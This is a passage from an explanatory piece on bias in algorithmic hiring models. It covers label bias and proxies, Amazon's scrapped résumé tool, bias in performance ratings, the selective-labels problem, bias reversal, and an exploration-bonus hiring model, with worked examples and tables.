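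Many proxies carry some information relevant to the job. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an employer whose algorithm recommends 60 men and 40 women when it uses applicants' college majors, and 50 of each when it doesn't. A major can matter a good deal for some jobs, so dropping it may remove useful information. Dropping dance, in the earlier example, would remove none. It is hard to tell these two kinds of feature apart, and a model trained on biased decisions doesn't help, because both kinds predict who got hired.

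The harm from label bias depends heavily on how strong the proxies are. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took seven public datasets, none of them about hiring, and switched some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They trained models on the altered data and tested them on the original labels. In an income dataset, the other features predicted sex with an AUC of 93%. When the researchers relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners, the gap between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women that the model correctly identified grew from 8 percentage points to 21. In an employment dataset, the features predicted ethnicity with an AUC of only 68%. The gap between groups there grew from 5 points to 9, even when the researchers switched every favourable label in the disadvantaged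 group. The model became less favourable to both groups, as in the hiring example without a proxy, where a suitable man's score falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

Collecting more records from the disadvantaged group doesn't fix biased labels either. In six of Ceccon and colleagues' eight comparisons with a fifth of the labels switched, leaving that group out of the training data gave a smaller gap, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. In the hiring example, adding another 1,000 women judged by the same recruiters would only reinforce the model's score of 0.30 for suitable women.

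### Amazon's résumé models

The best-known example of a biased hiring model is one Amazon built for itself. Later accounts rely on a Reuters story, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which cites five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building software to search the web for people worth recruiting and rate them from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

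By 2015 the company had realized that the models' ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs weren't neutral between men and women. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. They gave little weight to common programming skills. One source said the models favoured verbs more typical of male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

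Engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to "these particular terms". The sources told Dastin that this did not guarantee the programs wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways, which fits what Parasurama and Sedoc later found about ordinary language. Because of faults in the underlying data, the models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were almost random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles, and one source said that a new team had formed to try automated screening again, with a focus on diversity.

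Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires, but never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

People who retell the story often add to it or leave things out:

- **Why Amazon dropped it.** The headline of Meyer's *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (2018), which Fortune ran the same day, gives the company's failure to stop the discrimination as the reason. The near-random results are missing from that explanation, and they would have been reason enough to drop any tool.
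- **Whether anyone used it.** Brookings describes the tool as never used, which is close to Amazon's own position. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Rishi Bommasani, who led the study of pymetrics' records, said that Amazon "almost deployed" it. Neither version mentions that recruiters saw its recommendations.
- **What it predicted.** Parasurama and Sedoc write that the model learned from hiring data that men were more likely to be hired. Dastin mentions patterns in submitted résumés but never says what outcome the models predicted. The case may well be one of label bias in hiring decisions, but the Reuters story doesn't establish it.

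The missing target matters because a mostly male pool of applicants does not by itself explain the penalty. If 900 men and 100 women apply and recruiters hire 20% of each, the word "women's" doesn't help predict who got hired, however rarely it appears. Amazon may have hired a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. Or the team may have trained the models to find people who resembled those already on file, in which case having mostly men on file could produce the penalty. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, favours something like the second explanation and suggests that few Amazon engineers had attended the women's colleges.

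Islev and colleagues offer a third explanation, which doesn't require biased labels. If a model lacks information that matters for the job and is related to gender, it can use gendered words as a proxy for it. This happened in their experiment, where a text-based model trained on the admissions officers' original scores favoured women by 0.67 points. The gap almost disappeared in models that also had better information on applicants' academic records. Nobody can say which explanation is right without Amazon's data, and more than one may be.

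### The "Jared" who played lacrosse

Another popular story, about a résumé-screening tool, appears to come from an October 2018 Quartz article in which the employment lawyer Mark Girouard described a client that was considering buying one. Girouard said an audit found that the algorithm treated being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as the two factors most indicative of job performance. The client decided not to use the tool.

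The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins retells this fairly accurately in *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023). OnLabor's *What's the Deal with Algorithmic Discrimination?* gives it as an example of a system that learns from biased hiring decisions, although the tool predicted how well employees would perform. Brookings attributes the lacrosse detail to Amazon's tool, qualified with "supposedly", but the Reuters story doesn't mention lacrosse.

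The anecdote is weak evidence because it is a lawyer's second-hand account that doesn't give the vendor's name, the number of employees in the data or the weights in the model. The link between the first name and good performance could easily have been a coincidence. Suppose half of a client's staff count as good performers and 40 first names each belong to exactly three employees. By chance alone, about five of those names would have a perfect record. Lacrosse is more serious because, as Brookings notes, its players tend to be affluent white men, although experience of team sports might also help people work together. A vendor could spot either factor by reading a list of the largest weights, as apparently happened here, but a preference spread over thousands of ordinary words would be much harder to find.

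### When a model averages out recruiters' whims

Defenders of these models can reply that a model fitted to many recruiters' past decisions blends their habits and assesses every applicant the same way, whereas one recruiter may dislike career gaps and another may be harsher before lunch. In Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, the economist Mitch Hoffman says that structured signals can make decisions less variable in some contexts, though they still need careful validation and monitoring.

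In Islev and colleagues' formula, only the difference between the groups' average errors carries over into the model, so errors unrelated to group do not. Suppose ten recruiters each read a random tenth of the applications. Five hire 50% of suitable men and 30% of suitable women, and the other five do the reverse. Together they hire 40% of each group, so the model scores every suitable person 0.40, and an applicant's chances no longer depend on which recruiter reads the application. That would be an improvement for both men and women.

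If ten recruiters favour men on average, a model trained on their combined decisions learns that average bias. Suppose some of them treat men and women equally and others favour men by 40 points, for an average gap of 20. The model then applies the 20-point gap to everyone, including women whose applications would have gone to a fair recruiter.

Averaging out recruiters' quirks also requires many decisions and a fairly random assignment of applications to recruiters. At a small client where one manager made most of the decisions, the data mostly reflects that manager's whims. If the harshest recruiter handled all the applications from one city, the model will give lower scores to applicants from that city, and therefore to any group that mostly lives there.

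Even where averaging works, consistency harms the group that recruiters disfavoured. The 120 women in the first example got their jobs because recruiters didn't treat all suitable women alike. If a model instead scores every suitable woman 0.30 and every suitable man 0.50, an employer that fills its places from the top of the list will hire none of the women. It takes experiments to find out whether real models do better than real recruiters, but an employer can check for this effect beforehand by counting how many women and men would pass the cut-off it plans to use.

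## Are performance ratings a better target?

Many clients have their vendor predict outcomes after hiring, such as supervisors' ratings, sales or length of stay. These outcomes are closer to what an employer wants to know than a recruiter's decision, and an employer defending a tool in court has to show that its scores relate to the job. Post-hire outcomes also reflect months or years of work, whereas a recruiter may have spent half a minute on a résumé.

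Using performance ratings as labels replaces the recruiter's opinion with a supervisor's. Raghavan and colleagues warn that job evaluations can be biased against minorities, and Fabris and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Supervisors may hold stereotypes about who is competent, and they may give higher ratings to people they get on with, which hurts groups with few members in management.

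### Racial gaps in ratings

The largest body of evidence compares Black and white employees. McKay and McDaniel (2006), in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, pooled 97 studies in which both groups worked for the same organization. On average, white employees scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average Black employee in these studies scored above about 39% of white employees. The gap varied a lot with the measure:

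| Measure of performance | Gap in standard deviations | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Job knowledge test | 0.53 | 9 |
| Work sample (a simulated task) | 0.42 | 23 |
| Overall job performance | 0.35 | 302 |
| Core tasks of the job | 0.21 | 93 |
| Promotion | 0.18 | 7 |
| Helping beyond assigned duties | 0.13 | 31 |
| Absence and lateness | 0.09 | 20 |
| Accidents | −0.06 | 6 |

A gap in ratings alone doesn't show how much rater bias contributed to it. Supervisors may mark Black employees down, Black employees may get worse assignments or less support, or the two groups may differ in skills the job needs. McKay and McDaniel discuss all of these explanations but call their discussion largely speculative. They note that the gap tends to be wider on measures more closely tied to cognitive test scores, but this doesn't rule out rater bias or differences in assignments and support.

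One way to look for rater bias is to compare ratings with things employers can count, such as units produced or days absent. If supervisors were marking Black employees down, the gap should be wider in the ratings. McKay and McDaniel found a slightly wider gap in ratings (0.28) than in counted or mechanically scored measures (0.22). *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance* (Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko, 2003) found similar or somewhat larger gaps in the objective measures. Pooled comparisons like these can mix different workplaces. *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance* (Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman, 1986) avoided this by using 53 samples with both kinds of measure for the same employees, and found almost identical gaps of 0.21 for objective measures and 0.20 for ratings. However, a 2002 analysis by Chung-Yan and Cronshaw found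 a wider gap in ratings (0.30) than in objective measures (0.12).

On balance, these comparisons show little sign of a large average bias by supervisors against Black employees, but they can't rule one out. Some supervisors may inflate Black employees' ratings to avoid legal trouble, which would partly hide other supervisors' prejudice. The comparisons also assume that the objective measures are fair, and a study of French cashiers, described below, gives good reason to doubt that.

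The rater's own race also seems to matter. McKay and McDaniel cite a 1985 analysis by Kraiger and Ford in which white raters scored white people 0.37 standard deviations higher than Black people, and Black raters scored Black people 0.45 higher than white people. If the raters were judging similar people, the two sets of scores can't both be accurate. But few of the studies had Black raters, and the analysis mixed laboratory experiments with real workplaces. Kraiger and Ford later found, in *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings* (1990), that ratings followed measured work performance more closely for Black employees than for white ones. This suggests that other things counted for more in white employees' ratings, so the same rating may not mean quite the same thing for both groups.

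Most of these studies are decades old, but recent data also show gaps. Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal (2025), in *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted*, studied four review cycles at a multinational financial firm. Managers generally rated white women above men, and people of color below white employees. The gaps did not change in a cycle when managers could not see employees' self-ratings, because managers anchored on ratings from previous years. A vendor that averages several years of ratings may therefore be counting one early judgement several times. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance* (2025), one of the researchers said that they had no objective performance data and could not prove bias, though the pattern should give the company pause.

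### How far supervisors agree

Ratings also vary with who gives them. For years, researchers put the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee at only about 0.52, according to *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, found a higher average correlation of 0.65 in 22 samples where both raters were direct supervisors. They argue that older studies often compared a direct supervisor with a more senior manager who saw less of the employee's work. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) also reports 0.65, based on 132 samples, with 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others.

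Speer and colleagues found that two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlated at 0.67 when the ratings were collected for research, but at 0.60 when they were made for ordinary business purposes, as the ratings in a client's files usually are. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.60 means that only about half the people one supervisor puts in the top fifth would be in another supervisor's top fifth. A model trained on "top performers" may therefore be learning from a list that would be quite different if the client had assigned its supervisors differently.

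Random disagreement among supervisors tends to average out, but a bias they share doesn't. Measures of agreement can't detect a shared bias, because two supervisors who both underrate the same group can still agree perfectly about who is best within it.

Using software instead of supervisors to rate employees may not help much. Human ratings tend to be lenient and to cluster near the middle of the scale, so small differences decide who counts as a top performer. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (2026) reports that large language models showed the same patterns when they rated people one at a time without clear objective standards.

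### Women's "potential"

Some employers rate employees on their potential as well as their past performance. In *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue (2022) studied 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain. Once a year, supervisors placed each employee on a "nine box" grid, scoring performance and potential as low, medium or high. Women made up 56% of entry-level workers in the chain's stores but 14% of district managers.

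Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating but 28% less likely to get the top potential rating. The *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) reports annual promotion rates of 12.6% for men and 11.0% for women. Differences in potential ratings accounted for 0.9 percentage points of that 1.6-point gap, while performance ratings slightly narrowed it.

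To test whether supervisors were right that women had less potential, the researchers compared men and women with the same performance and potential ratings. The women got higher performance ratings the following year, but supervisors still gave them lower potential ratings. Because supervisors also gave the performance ratings, the researchers checked sales figures, which they had for about 1,060 workers. Women sold more relative to their goals than men did.

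The gender gap in potential ratings may exist partly because supervisors used the ratings to keep people. Men were more likely to quit after missing a promotion, and supervisors gave higher potential ratings to employees they thought might leave. But differences in this risk explain only 12–14% of the gap. Benson and colleagues also point to stereotyping.

A vendor building a model for this chain could train it on either the potential ratings or the performance ratings. The potential ratings would favour men and the performance ratings would slightly favour women, although the same supervisors gave both on the same form. Despite their bias, the potential ratings still helped predict performance. The researchers estimated that if the chain ignored both potential and gender, the promotion gap would nearly disappear, but the people it promoted would perform somewhat worse on average.

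### Checking a model against the ratings it learned from

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees in group A and 1,000 in group B. Performance follows the same bell curve in both groups, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Supervisors rate group A accurately but rate everyone in group B 0.3 too low. The company defines a top performer as anyone with a rating above 0.84, which is the top 20% of an accurately rated group. Someone in group B needs a true performance above 1.14 to get that rating, and only about 13% of the group perform that well.

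| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True performance above 0.84 | 200 | 200 |
| Rating above 0.84 | 200 | 127 |

Suppose the vendor's model has enough information, including proxies for group, to predict these labels perfectly. When the vendor tests it on employees who weren't in the training data, its predictions match every label, so its measured error rates are zero in both groups. Yet it misses 73 of the 200 people in group B (37%) who actually perform at the top level.

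A fair model would do worse on this test. If it identified all 200 true top performers in each group, its predictions would differ from the ratings for 73 people, all in group B. The vendor would conclude that the model was less accurate and overrated group B, and might adjust it until it matched the supervisors' bias.

This is circular validation, because the vendor checks the model against the same kind of ratings it learned from. A test for predictive bias, the standard among psychologists, has the same weakness if it uses those ratings to measure performance. The vendor can see that supervisors labelled 20% of one group and 13% of the other as top performers, an impact ratio of 0.64. As with hiring records, the vendor can't tell from the gap alone what caused it. Finding the cause requires a different measure of performance, which is why Benson and colleagues turned to sales.

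The disparity also grows as the definition of a top performer gets stricter. If the client counts only ratings above 1.645, the top 5% of group A qualify but only 2.6% of group B do, and the ratio between the two rates falls to 0.52. A modest bias in ratings therefore has the largest effect when a vendor trains on a small set of star employees, as pymetrics did.

### Sales and output

Sales and output figures don't require anyone's opinion of the employee, but they also depend on where and when people work. McKay and McDaniel call it opportunity bias when one group has less chance to do well, and mention police forces that assigned Black and white officers to areas with different crime rates. An officer's arrest count would then partly reflect the crime rate in the assigned area.

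The chain that Benson and colleagues studied partly addressed this problem by setting sales goals centrally, based on factors such as location, month and the exact shift. Suppose one employee sells $300 an hour against a goal of $250, and another sells $360 against a goal of $400. The first employee sold less but did better with the opportunities available. An adjustment like this can't account for everything that affects a person's results, and it misses how a manager treats them.

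Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, measured that effect in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. They followed 204 new cashiers over 4,371 working days and classed about 28% as minority workers because their names suggested North African or sub-Saharan African origin. New cashiers couldn't choose their shifts, which a computer program assigned, so each worked with different managers more or less by chance.

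The researchers gave managers an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort names and words. Managers got a higher bias score if they sorted faster when North African names shared a side of the screen with words like "incompetent". They then compared each cashier's work under more and less biased managers, using the change among other cashiers to account for some managers being worse at the job overall.

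When the manager's bias score was one standard deviation higher, minority cashiers' absence rate rose by about one percentage point relative to their colleagues', against an overall average of 1.6%. On days they came in, they worked 3.3 minutes less, mainly because they were less likely to stay past the end of a shift. They scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, compared with an average of 18.5, and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. The scanners accurately recorded a speed that the manager had already affected.

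The researchers think the results arose because biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, and cashiers worked better for managers they remembered. Open hostility doesn't seem to be the cause. In a later survey, minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers, and they said these managers asked them to clean less often.

Minority cashiers performed about as well as the others when averaged over all managers, at the 53rd percentile. Glover and colleagues estimate that they performed at the 79th percentile on days with unbiased managers. A vendor that compared average scanning speeds would find no gap and might reasonably conclude that scanning speed was a fair target. A model trained on those speeds would underestimate how well minority applicants could do under unbiased managers.

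The study covers only one chain, and its bias test is noisy, with the same person's scores on two occasions correlating at only about 0.56. That noise should make the measured effects too small. Only 13% of the managers showed no bias against minorities, so the 79th-percentile estimate is less certain than the direction of the effect. The researchers also can't fully rule out that bad experiences with earlier minority workers shaped managers' scores. Even so, the study undermines the argument that ratings must be fair when output shows a similar gap, because the same manager can affect both.

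Customers can also bias the data. Customer Experience Dive reports on University of Toronto research in which customers rated non-white workers slightly lower on multi-point scales, such as five stars, and the gap was enough to affect those workers' income. A two-point scale reduced the bias.

### Retention

Clients like length of stay as a target because replacing people is expensive and the dates are in payroll records. But how long someone stays depends on both how well they suit the job and how their employer treats them.

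The French cashiers, for example, averaged about two absences over a six-month contract, and more than three could get them fired. At roughly four shifts a week, a one-percentage-point rise in the absence rate means about one more absence per contract. A minority cashier who often worked with biased managers would therefore be closer to dismissal. The chain offered only 30–40% of the cashiers another contract, basing the decision on their recorded performance and managers' opinions. Glover and colleagues had no data on who got new contracts, so this effect on retention is an inference from the chain's rules.

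Ratings affect retention elsewhere too. Harvard Kennedy School, describing the study of the financial firm, notes that ratings influence pay, promotions, project assignments and who stays. If supervisors underrate a group, its members get fewer raises and have more reason to leave. A vendor that switches from ratings to length of stay may pick up the same bias a year later. Commutes also affect how long people stay, and Fabris and colleagues point out that past discrimination has shaped where people live and which areas have good public transport.

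The bias doesn't always run against the group one would expect. In the retail chain, women were less likely to leave than men, so a model trained on length of stay might favour women. Men may have left more often partly because they got more outside offers, in which case staying would be a sign of having fewer alternatives. McKay and McDaniel found that supervisors rated Black employees lower than white ones, but employers dismissed Black employees less often, by 0.30 standard deviations. They advise caution about the dismissal result, which comes from only six samples.

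### Choosing a target with care

The call centre in the earlier examples could start by breaking "good agent" into outcomes it can check separately, such as resolving a call without the customer ringing back. It could compare each result with the norm for that type of call and shift, as the retail chain did with its sales goals. It should separate dismissals from resignations and leave out people whose temporary contracts expired.

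If it needs ratings, it can ask supervisors about specific things an agent did rather than about the agent's potential. It can also have someone grade a sample of call transcripts without knowing who the agent was. If night-shift agents do as well as everyone else on the anonymous grades but get lower ratings from their supervisors, the client has evidence of rater bias that the ratings alone couldn't provide. If agents rotate between supervisors, it can also check, as Glover and colleagues did, whether one group's results drop under particular supervisors.

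The vendor could then train a model on each of two or three targets and compare which applicants each model would pass. The choice of target should depend on what the job requires. McKay and McDaniel suggest including qualities such as helpfulness, where the racial gap is smaller. They add that a US employer must be able to defend these qualities as job-related, and that courts may doubt measures of anything beyond formal duties.

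Adjusting for conditions can also go too far. If the call centre compares night-shift agents only with each other, it will no longer see that poor training on that shift makes all of them worse at the job.

Small clients can't do most of this. With 25 employees in each of two groups, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.3 standard deviations or more about 29% of the time. A client would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, which is more than many employers have in one job.

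## What can a model learn about people who were never hired?

Performance ratings, even perfectly fair ones, exist only for people the employer hired. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, using the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

An employer can check whether a model would have rejected its good employees, but not whether the model would have found good people among the applicants it turned down, even though finding them may be why the employer wanted the model. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a similar problem from consulting for a company that made very small loans. When a model rejected someone a loan officer had approved, D'Amour could check the records to see whether the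 borrower had repaid. When the model approved someone an officer had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

Suppose a client had 1,000 applicants and hired 100 of them. A model would also have picked 100, including 40 of the people the client hired, and 32 of those 40 did well. Nobody knows how the other 60 would have done, so the share of the model's picks who would have done well could be anywhere from 32%, if all 60 had failed, to 92%, if all had succeeded. The more a model disagrees with past recruiters, the wider this range becomes. D'Amour explains that a randomized trial can narrow it, because people hire different applicants with a model's help than without it, and the employer sees how both groups do. Without an experiment, the employer has to make assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when decision-makers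 see information missing from the records, the data alone can yield only a range.

*Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) points out that real applicants are more varied than the people an employer hired, although the simplest assumption is that the two groups are alike. A common correction gives extra weight to hired people who resemble the rejected applicants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) warns that standard corrections often fail, even when the records include everything the decision-makers saw. For instance, if recruiters rejected every applicant without a degree, the data contain no employee without one who could be given extra weight.

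### How prejudice in the data can reverse

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth found that a model trained on prejudiced decisions does not necessarily repeat the prejudice, despite the common belief that it must. The result depends on which label the vendor uses and whose records are in the training data.

Suppose suitability for a job is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among the applicants in each of two groups, A and B. Recruiters can judge it accurately, but nobody records what they notice. They hire everyone in group A above 60 and everyone in group B above 80. The vendor knows only each applicant's group, whether the employer hired them and, for those it hired, how well they performed. Assume performance equals suitability.

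A model trained on who got hired gives group A a score of 40% and group B a score of 20%, so it favours A, as the recruiters did. A model trained on how the hires performed favours B. Hires from group B have an average performance rating of 90, compared with 80 for hires from group A, because recruiters held group B to a higher standard. The model has no data on that standard, so it predicts 90 for everyone in group B.

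A vendor could also train on all applicants and record a performance of zero for everyone the recruiters rejected. Group A would then average 0.4 × 80 = 32 and group B 0.2 × 90 = 18, so the model would again favour A. The table shows what each model would predict for group B if the recruiters had set a different bar for it. Group A's bar stays at 60, so its predictions remain 40%, 80 and 32.

| Bar for group B | Trained on who got hired | Trained on how hires performed | Rejected applicants counted as zero |
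|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 70 | 42 |
| 60 (same as A) | 40% | 80 | 32 |
| 80 | 20% | 90 | 18 |
| 90 | 10% | 95 | 9.5 |

Rambachan and Roth use the term "bias reversal" for the pattern in the third column, where the model scores a group higher the more prejudiced recruiters are against it. In the second and fourth columns, the model inherits the prejudice. Reversal can also hurt a group that recruiters favour, as the first row shows. If an employer lowered its bar for group B to 40, its performance model would give the group lower scores.

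The reversed bias is still an error, because the true average is 50 in both groups and the model overrates group A by 30 points and group B by 40. An employer that relied on the score alone would hire everyone in group B before anyone in group A. Group B's advantage might not last, though. Suppose the employer already had 200 hires from group B, averaging 90, and the model led it to hire another 200 from that group at random, who would average about 50. The group's average would drop to about 70, and the next version of the model would favour group A.

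Deleting group membership doesn't necessarily prevent the reversal, because proxies can still produce it. Suppose group A is 1,000 men and group B is 1,000 women, and that, as in the earlier example, dance appears on 60% of the women's résumés and 10% of the men's. The recruiters hire 160 people who mention dance (120 women and 40 men), and their performance averages 87.5. They also hire 440 who don't (80 women and 360 men), and their performance averages 81.8. A model trained on performance therefore scores dancers higher, whereas the model trained on hiring decisions scored them lower. Rambachan and Roth show that if proxies reveal group membership only weakly, more prejudice can move the gap between groups in either direction.

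They also ran a simulation with New York police records of people stopped and searched. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model, and discarded some of the searches to create datasets with different amounts of prejudice against Black pedestrians. As the prejudice grew, a model trained on whether searches found contraband rated fewer Black pedestrians as high-risk. Models trained on the decision to search, or on data that counted people nobody searched as carrying nothing, rated more of them as high-risk. The simulation shows that the reversal can appear in real records, but the researchers created the prejudice themselves, and the records came from policing rather than hiring.

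### What the reversal depends on

The hiring example relies on several assumptions, and an employer can't easily check all of them:

- **Recruiters know something the model doesn't.** If the records included an exact test of suitability, the model would predict 85 for anyone who scored 85, whatever their group. The reversal would disappear.
- **Recruiters judge both groups equally well and only set different bars.** If they couldn't judge group B at all and hired from it at random, its hires would average 50 and the model would favour A. Random errors are less of a problem. Rambachan and Roth prove that, under a fairly mild condition on the errors, more prejudice still raises the model's predictions for the group.
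- **Performance ratings are fair.** If supervisors rated everyone in group B 15 points too low, its hires would average 75 and the model would favour A. A bias of 0.3 standard deviations, as in the earlier example about ratings, would be about 9 points here and would nearly cancel the reversal.

The proofs also assume enough data to estimate each average exactly. A client with three hires from group B can't rely on that.

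Selective labels can also defeat a vendor's attempt to make a model fair. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied models adjusted to pass the same share of good candidates from each group. Suppose a test measures suitability exactly, everyone who scores above 50 could do the job well, and scores are spread evenly within each group. The vendor sets cut-offs that would pass 75% of the good current employees in each group. Employees from group A score from 60 to 100, so their cut-off is 70. Those from group B score from 80 to 100, so theirs is 85. Among all the applicants who could do the job well, the tool passes 60% from group A but only 30% from group B, even though the pass rates were equal among employees.

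Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, the unfairness that remains after a model is adjusted for fairness falls on the group that past decisions disadvantaged. They also tested this on the New York police records and found that the adjustment repeated the original injustice. Their correction reweights the data to match the people the tool will judge. In hiring, the vendor would need information about applicants as well as employees to do this.

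### The standard model in *Hiring as Exploration*

Li and colleagues tested a different response to selective labels, which is to interview some applicants because the model had little data on people like them. They used applications to the Fortune 500 company described earlier. Its jobs required a bachelor's degree, and it preferred people with a master's or a technical major, and often programming experience. Recruiters screened applicants without meeting them, using only their answers on an online form. Those who passed usually had an interview about a business or data problem, and those who did well met the people they would work with. The hiring team then voted on whether to make an offer.

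The model predicted whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if the firm interviewed them. The researchers could observe this only for people the firm had interviewed, so they trained the model on 2,617 of the 48,719 applicants from 2016 and 2017. They could have used every applicant by predicting the recruiters' interview decisions instead, or by counting everyone without an interview as a failure. Both methods are common, but the researchers rejected them because they treat a recruiter's decision as if it were the right one. These are the two kinds of training that inherit prejudice in the example above.

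With this target, the model avoids copying the recruiters who screened applications, but it still copies the team that voted at the end, and any prejudice that team had is in the labels. Li and colleagues accept this and ask only whether a model could improve the firm's choices by the firm's own standard.

Their standard model, the logit LASSO described earlier, predicted which interviewees the firm hired with an AUC of 64%. The researchers then applied it to the 39,947 applications that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019, retraining it after every 100 applicants. Each month it selected as many people as the recruiters had interviewed, 2,275 in all.

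### A bonus for uncertainty

The alternative starts from the same model and adds a bonus for applicants whose prospects are harder to estimate. It treats hiring as what statisticians call a contextual bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may never discover a better one. Taking the best current estimate is called exploitation, and trying something in order to learn about it is called exploration. Li and colleagues used an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which scores each applicant like this:

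score = Ê[Y | X; D] + α × B(X; D)

where

B(X; D) = √[(X − X̄)′ V⁻¹ (X − X̄)]

V = Σ (Xⱼ − X̄)(Xⱼ − X̄)′, summed over everyone in the training data

- Y is 1 if the applicant would receive and accept an offer after an interview, and 0 otherwise. X is the list of the applicant's features, and D is the training data so far.
- Ê[Y | X; D] is the estimated chance of a hire. The standard model uses this part alone.
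- B is the exploration bonus. X − X̄ is how far the applicant's features are from the average, so unusual applicants get more.
- V records how much each feature varies in the training data, and how features vary together. It grows as the firm interviews more people. The formula uses its inverse, V⁻¹, so the bonus is large for features that are rare in the data and shrinks as evidence about them builds up.
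- α sets how much the bonus counts. The researchers used 1.96, the multiplier in an ordinary 95% confidence interval.

Suppose the only feature is whether an applicant went to community college. Of the 2,500 people in the training data, 100 did, and the firm hired 10% of them and 20% of the others. The standard model therefore gives community-college applicants a score of 0.10 and everyone else 0.20. The exploring model adds 0.19 to the community-college applicants' scores and 0.01 to everyone else's, so the community-college applicants rank higher, at 0.29 against 0.21.

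If the firm then interviews 400 more community-college applicants, their bonus drops to 0.08. If it still hires only 10% of them, their score is 0.18 against 0.22 for the others, and the model no longer ranks them above the others. If it hires many more, the estimate rises and they no longer need the bonus.

The formula gives a bonus for any unusual feature, such as a theatre degree at a firm that mostly interviews engineers. It has no diversity goal, so an applicant from a large group can also get a high bonus for an uncommon education or work history.

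### Whom each model would have interviewed

| | Applicants | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Women | about 33% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviews that lead to a hire | unknown | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

For 2,275 interviews, the recruiters chose about 214 Black or Hispanic applicants. The standard model would have chosen about 96 and the exploring model about 553. Both models would have chosen more women than the recruiters did, so a model can select more women while selecting fewer Black or Hispanic applicants.

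When Li and colleagues trained the models to predict offers instead of hires, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants fell below 2% under the standard model and was about 15% under the exploring model. The standard model's lower figure therefore doesn't come from Black and Hispanic applicants turning down offers.

The recruiters interviewed Black applicants at a lower rate than others, and the standard model, which learned only from people they had interviewed, was even less favourable to Black and Hispanic applicants. This doesn't contradict bias reversal, which requires recruiters to pick up on quality that the records miss. At this firm they saw little information that the researchers lacked, and the test described below found no sign that they could spot hidden quality. Prejudice in the final vote could also have lowered the model's scores, though the study can't show whether there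 was any.

### Three ways to handle the missing outcomes

Li and colleagues knew the race and sex of everyone each model picked, so they could calculate the shares in the table directly. The hiring yields are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the people the models chose. The researchers used three methods to estimate how those people would have done.

The first method looked only at people the firm had interviewed. The researchers built another model to imitate the recruiters' interview choices, then selected the half of the interviewees that each model scored highest. The firm hired 16.7% of the people selected only by the standard model and 7.5% of those selected only by the recruiter model. Comparing the exploring model with the recruiter model gave 16.6% and 6.3%. This method uses only real outcomes, but it could be unfair to recruiters because it leaves out the applicants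 they rejected before interview, and they may be good at rejecting hopeless ones.

The second method, inverse propensity weighting, covers all applicants. If applicants with a certain background had a 5% chance of an interview, each one the firm interviewed stands in for 20. This method produced the yields of 32% and 27%. It works only if everyone the models picked had some chance of an interview, which held in the researchers' estimates, and if recruiters didn't choose applicants based on information missing from the data. That second condition is plausible because recruiters read the same standardized forms, although they could see the name of an applicant's university, while the data recorded only its rank.

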